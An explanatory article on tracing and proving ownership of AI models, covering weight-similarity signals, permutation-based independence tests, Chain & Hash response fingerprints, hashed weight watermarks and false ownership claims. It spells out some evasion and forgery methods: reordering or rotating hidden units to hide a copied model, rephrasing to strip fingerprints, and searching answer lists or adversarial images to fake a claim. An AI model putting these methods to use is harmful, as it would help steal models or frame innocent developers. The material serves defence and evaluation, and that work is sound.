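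False alarms add up in the same way. If each honest reply has a 1% chance of failing, an honest provider has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60 checks. The auditor therefore needs a more exact second test before accusing anyone. If the provider recorded the batch sizes and the other conditions, the auditor can rerun the suspicious reply bit for bit, which rules out rounding as an explanation.

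## Testing where altered weights came from

Reproducing a reply bit for bit requires the original weights, but people who copy a model often change them. Fine-tuning, quantizing or merging a model (blending its weights with another model's) changes its digest, so the digest can no longer link the copy to its source. A company that passes off someone else's model as its own won't sign a record of the change, so outsiders have to look for traces of the original model in the weights or the replies.

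These traces can show that two models share an origin, which matters to buyers who want to know what a product contains. Cisco gives the example of Cursor, a maker of coding software, which built its model Composer 2 partly on the openly released Kimi 2.5. The traces can also help a developer prove ownership in a dispute, but this is harder because the accuser may be the one cheating.

### Cisco's five signals

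Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program, compares two models whose weights are available. It first checks their architecture descriptions and, if these are inconclusive, calculates five signals from the weights.

Two of the signals use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one token in a model's vocabulary. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space. Embedding anchor similarity compares the arrows' geometry, which differs between training runs and survives fine-tuning. Embedding norm distribution compares the arrows' lengths, which reflect how often each token occurred in the training text.

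The norm layer fingerprint uses the normalization layers, small sets of learned factors that keep the numbers inside a model at a workable size. These factors hardly change during fine-tuning. The layer energy profile compares how the energy of the weights, usually the sum of their squares, varies from the first layer to the last.

The fifth signal, weight-value cosine, compares the weights themselves. It is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two independent random matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, it typically differs from 0 by about 0.0002. If fine-tuning adds random changes 5% as large as the original weights, the cosine between the original and fine-tuned weights is still about 0.999.

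The program combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a shared origin. It leaves the tokenizer out of the score because independent developers often use the same one. It can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models.

Cisco tested its program on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. These figures imply that the program missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. This explains the missed pairs but not the false match. The program recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized model in the test.

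The architecture check needs more caution because two laboratories can independently train models with the same published design. Cisco says the check can classify models with identical specifications as related, but also that a configuration file cannot show whether somebody copied the weights. In a dispute, an examiner should therefore always compare the weights.

Cisco's list of test cases doesn't include deliberate disguises. Reordering the hidden units leaves the embeddings, the normalization layers and the sums of squares unchanged, but it ruins the direct comparison of weights. Rescaling the units can change the energy profile too. A thief who knows the five signals could try to lower the score in these ways without changing the model's replies.

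### Testing for independence

A score of 0.70 doesn't show how often unrelated models would reach it by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates this probability, called a p-value. The test's null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to refute, is that the two models started training from independent random weights.

The test relies on the freedom to reorder hidden units. Before training, no unit has a special position, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. So if two models are independent, unit 17 of one should be no more similar to unit 17 of the other than to any other unit in that model. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its units in the same order as the original.

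One version of the test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the first model's units 99 times, measuring again after each shuffle. If none of the shuffled copies is as similar to the second model as the original was, the p-value is 1/100. Smaller p-values would need more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a quicker method. It pairs each unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other, using each unit once, and checks whether the pairs are in the original order. With five units, a random pairing matches the original order one time in 120. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, so even a rough agreement in order is practically impossible by chance.

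Combining the layers strengthens the evidence further. If each of 32 layers gave a weak p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the quick method gave a p-value below 10^−307, too small for the computer to represent. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independent models did.

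A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed one time in 100. It doesn't mean that the models are related with 99% probability. Comparing a model with 150 unrelated ones at this threshold would produce one or two false matches on average, so a database search needs a much stricter threshold.

Even a tiny p-value doesn't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. A large p-value doesn't prove independence, because a thief may have disguised the copy. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a model trained from random weights on another model's replies also counts as independent, although the other model's owner might call this theft.

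### Seeing through a disguise

A thief can defeat the simpler tests by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test for the gated layers that most current language models use. Each hidden unit in such a layer has one row in a "gate" matrix and another in an "up" matrix, and the layer multiplies the results from the two rows. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both rows together, or the model stops working.

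The test pairs the two models' units by their gate values, pairs them again by their up values, and compares the two pairings. Suppose the original units are a, b, c and the thief reorders them as c, a, b. Both pairings match the first original unit with the thief's second. The pairings agree whatever order the thief chose, but for independent models they agree only by chance.

Rescaling the weights doesn't help the thief, because the test compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. A subtler method is to rotate the embeddings and adjust the later layers to compensate. This changes most weights, but the rotation cancels out in the gate and up values, which the test calculates by running text through both models.

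The table compares three models with Llama 2 7B. The second column shows results from an earlier method by Zeng and colleagues, which multiplies certain weight matrices together to cancel out simple changes that disguise where the weights came from.

| Model | Similarity by the earlier method | p-value from unit order | Result from the two pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5, fine-tuned from Llama 2 | 0.99 to 1.00 | Below 10^−307 | Below 10^−307 |
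| The same model, disguised | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.69 | Below 10^−307 |
| AmberChat, independent | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The result in the last column isn't an exact p-value, because nobody can list every possible disguise, but it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs. Zhu and colleagues also replaced each of Vicuna's 32 gated layers in turn with one trained from scratch to imitate it. Even the weakest result was about 10^−26. They didn't replace all the layers at once, which would be a stronger attack but require more computing.

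The test can also trace parts of a model, which is useful after merging or pruning. It found that Llama 3.2 3B contains 28 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, all but layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. It also identified the parts of StripedHyena-Nous-7B that come from Mistral 7B.

### From shared origin to ownership

A shared origin doesn't prove ownership. Suppose Alder builds Heron by fine-tuning a public Llama model. Heron will match every other model based on that Llama model, and Alder could accuse any of their developers of theft. A judge should first check whether both models descend from a public one. An accuser could also copy the suspect's weights, fine-tune them and present the result as the original. A dated commitment to the accuser's weights exposes this, because the accuser could not have committed to the altered copy before the suspect's model existed.

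These comparisons also require the suspect model's weights, which a company that sells access through an API won't hand over willingly. Some developers therefore plant a mark in their models that shows up in the replies.

### Chain & Hash

In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) train a model to give unexpected answers to a few secret questions. A hash selects the answers, so the developer can't simply pick questions that another model already answers in the required way.

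1. The developer writes ten questions, either random strings of tokens or natural but unusual ones, and a list of 256 short answers such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question qᵢ, the developer computes SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R), where Q is the whole set of questions and R the list of answers. The last byte, a number from 0 to 255, selects the expected answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model until it gives each expected answer with a probability of at least 90%.
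4. In a dispute, the developer reveals the questions and the list. A judge recomputes the expected answers and puts the questions to the suspect's model.

Changing one question changes the expected answers to all ten. If a model picked its answers at random from the list, it would get all ten right with probability (1/256)^10 = 2^−80. However, Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim if as few as two of the ten answers match, which is far more likely to happen by chance.

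| Correct answers required | Chance that random answers from the list pass |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 3 of 10 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 in 4.4 billion |
| 10 of 10 | 1 in 2^80 |

An unmarked model can output anything, so it will usually match less often. Based on their measurements, Russinovich and colleagues assume one match in 1,000 questions and calculate a false-positive rate of 4.48 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 22,000.

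These rates assume that the accuser doesn't search for a match. Suppose an accuser asks somebody else's model ten ordinary questions and gets replies that begin with phrases on the list. The accuser can then reorder the list, which changes every hash and assigns new expected answers, without querying the model again. Within about 1,500 reorderings, one will probably make two of the replies match their expected answers. A laptop can try that many in less than a second. Russinovich and colleagues describe forgery without fine-tuning as computationally infeasible, but at a threshold of two matches that is true only if something prevents the accuser from searching.

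A higher threshold makes the search harder but lets more thieves escape detection. Asking more questions would help with both problems. Requiring 20 correct answers out of 100, the same proportion as two out of ten, would increase the search to about 2^92 attempts.

### A watermark that chooses its own weights

Other marks are stored in the weights themselves. In the simplest kind, the developer takes a list of weights w and a secret matrix K, and trains the model so that the signs of the numbers in wK encode a chosen string of bits. Anyone who has the weights can forge this mark without changing them, by making up a new K. The forger uses w as the column for each 1, which gives a positive number, and −w as the column for each 0, which gives a negative one.

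Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, prevent this by calculating the bits from the key with SHAKE-256, a hash function from the SHA-3 family. The forger can no longer choose the bits and then solve for a key, because any change to the key produces new bits. A random key matches about half of them. Yao and colleagues use 256 bits and require 88.28% to match, which is 226. The chance of this is

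(1/2^256) · Σ C(256, i), summed over i = 0 to 30,

where C(256, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong. They put it below 2^−128. The sum actually comes to about 2^−126, a difference that has no practical importance.

The bits also decide which weights carry the mark. The developer writes the bits along a list of weights, starting again from the first bit whenever they run out, and keeps the weights that line up with a 1. The developer then does the same with the weights that are left. After four rounds, about one weight in 16 remains. An attacker with another key selects different weights, and if the two selections are unrelated, the attacker's includes only about 6% of the developer's weights. Training a new mark into the attacker's selection should therefore do little damage to the developer's mark.

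Yao and colleagues tested forging and overwriting on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and compared their method, NeuralMark, with three others.

| Method | Bits matched by a forged mark | Original bits left after overwriting at 1,000 times the normal strength |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralMark | 49% | 100% |
| VanillaMark | 100% | 54% |
| GreedyMark | 51% | 50% |
| VoteMark | 100% | 59% |

Higher learning rates did more damage to NeuralMark. In one experiment, a high rate left only 61% of the mark's bits intact, but the classifier's accuracy also fell to 52%, compared with about 71% at a lower rate. The forging test tried only ten random marks, so the evidence against forgery comes mainly from the calculation. Most of the tested models were image classifiers, and the only language models were two small versions of GPT-2.

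The attacks did not include reordering units. NeuralMark locates the watermarked weights by position, so reordering would scramble the watermark until the owner restored the original order by matching the copy's units to the original's.

### How well marks survive

Chain & Hash did fairly well in Russinovich and colleagues' own tests. Reducing the weights to 8 bits lowered the probability of the expected answers by less than 2.5 percentage points. After an instruction-trained Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on medical conversations, a tester needed at most 25 queries for a 99% chance of getting two expected answers. The worst case was a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions, which took 270 queries.

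A thief who controls the service can also tamper with its input and output. Instructions such as "answer like a pirate" broke the mark completely in some models until the developers included similar instructions when training the mark into them. Having another model rephrase each question reduced the mark's strength from 99% to 79%. Rephrasing the replies left only two of ten answers recognisable, which is why the threshold is low. A thief could remove those two as well, but would have to pay to rephrase every reply and accept some loss of quality.

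Less independent evidence is available. *EverTracer* (2025) proposes a competing mark and compares it with a version of Chain & Hash, training all the methods with small adapters under the same settings. This shared setup is fair to the competitors but may not show each method at its best.

Marks have often done well in their designers' tests and then failed in other people's. Russinovich and colleagues found that one earlier mark almost disappeared when they told the model to be courteous. Another fell from 100% to below 10% under instructions about style, and an option that restored it to about 90% made the model worse at following instructions. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of weight matrices withstood simple disguises, but Zhu and colleagues later defeated it with a rotation. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence about whether somebody copied the model, though a surviving one is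 still useful.

### False claims

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied dishonest accusers who falsely claim ownership of models that nobody stole. Most designers of marks worry instead about thieves who remove the marks.

In many ownership schemes for image classifiers, the accuser presents pictures with unusual labels. If the suspect's model gives the same labels, the judge concludes that it is a copy. But tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and the same changes often work on other classifiers trained for the same task. An accuser can therefore train several models, prepare pictures that all of them mislabel, and expect an independent model to make the same mistakes.

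Liu and colleagues tried this against six schemes. They assumed that the accuser had to commit to the pictures with a trusted timestamp before the suspect's model existed. With a threshold midway between the results for independent and copied models, every false claim succeeded. One target was Amazon's commercial service Rekognition, whose training data and design they didn't know. It gave the prepared label for about 68% of the pictures, which is above the thresholds for all five schemes that count matching labels (3% to 56%). Preparing the pictures took about ten minutes of computing, in addition to training the accuser's own models.

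*FIT-Print* (2025) found that a simple, well-known way of altering pictures was enough to falsely claim some independent models. It proposes tying each test to a chosen target output. Specific wrong labels are generally harder to transfer between models than arbitrary ones, but Liu and colleagues also beat two schemes that required specific labels.

These experiments used image classifiers. For language models, an accuser might look for questions that most models answer the same way. Chain & Hash makes this harder because a small change to a question produces an unrelated expected answer, but the threshold is low enough that an accuser might still find enough matches by searching.

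### Which defences work

A judge can use several defences, and each stops different kinds of cheating.

| What the accuser does | Commitment dated before the suspect's model | Mark derived through a hash | Test drawn by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates a key that fits the suspect's model | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Tries many keys or question sets until one fits | Stops it if each model has only one commitment | Depends on the threshold | Stops it |
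| Prepares inputs in advance that fool most models | Doesn't stop it | Not enough alone | Stops it |

The commitment should cover the owner's model, the test questions and the expected answers, with a random value to keep them secret. A public log can show when it was filed. But an accuser could file thousands of commitments and later open only one that happens to match. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,500, 1,500 commitments would give about a 63% chance of at least one match with any given unrelated model. The judge must therefore either know how many commitments the accuser has filed or accept only one per model.

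Deriving the mark through a hash prevents the accuser from working backwards from the desired result, but this protection failed in DAWN, one of the schemes that Liu and colleagues attacked. DAWN chooses its wrong labels with a keyed hash that is designed to ignore small changes to a picture. The accuser could therefore learn the required label, then adjust the picture to produce it. More than 88% of the adjusted pictures kept the same hash.

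Having a third party draw the test is the strongest of the three defences. For a mark like Chain & Hash, the developer could first commit to the questions and the list of answers. The third party would then publish a random number, which the developer would include in every hash before training the model. Nobody could search for a convenient combination, because the questions would be fixed before the number was published. The developer would have to do this for every release, even if no dispute ever arose. If a test uses only features that the finished model already has, the third party can wait for a dispute before drawing it.

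The judge can also run the accuser's test on models known to be independent. If it flags those as stolen too, it doesn't support the claim. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who learns how these models respond could design a test that doesn't flag them, so the judge should limit claims or charge for them.

Innocent developers can do less to protect themselves. When Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to resist altered pictures, it gave the prepared labels 32.5% of the time, down from 94.3%, but its accuracy also fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. The false claim would still have succeeded under one scheme, which had a threshold of 29%.
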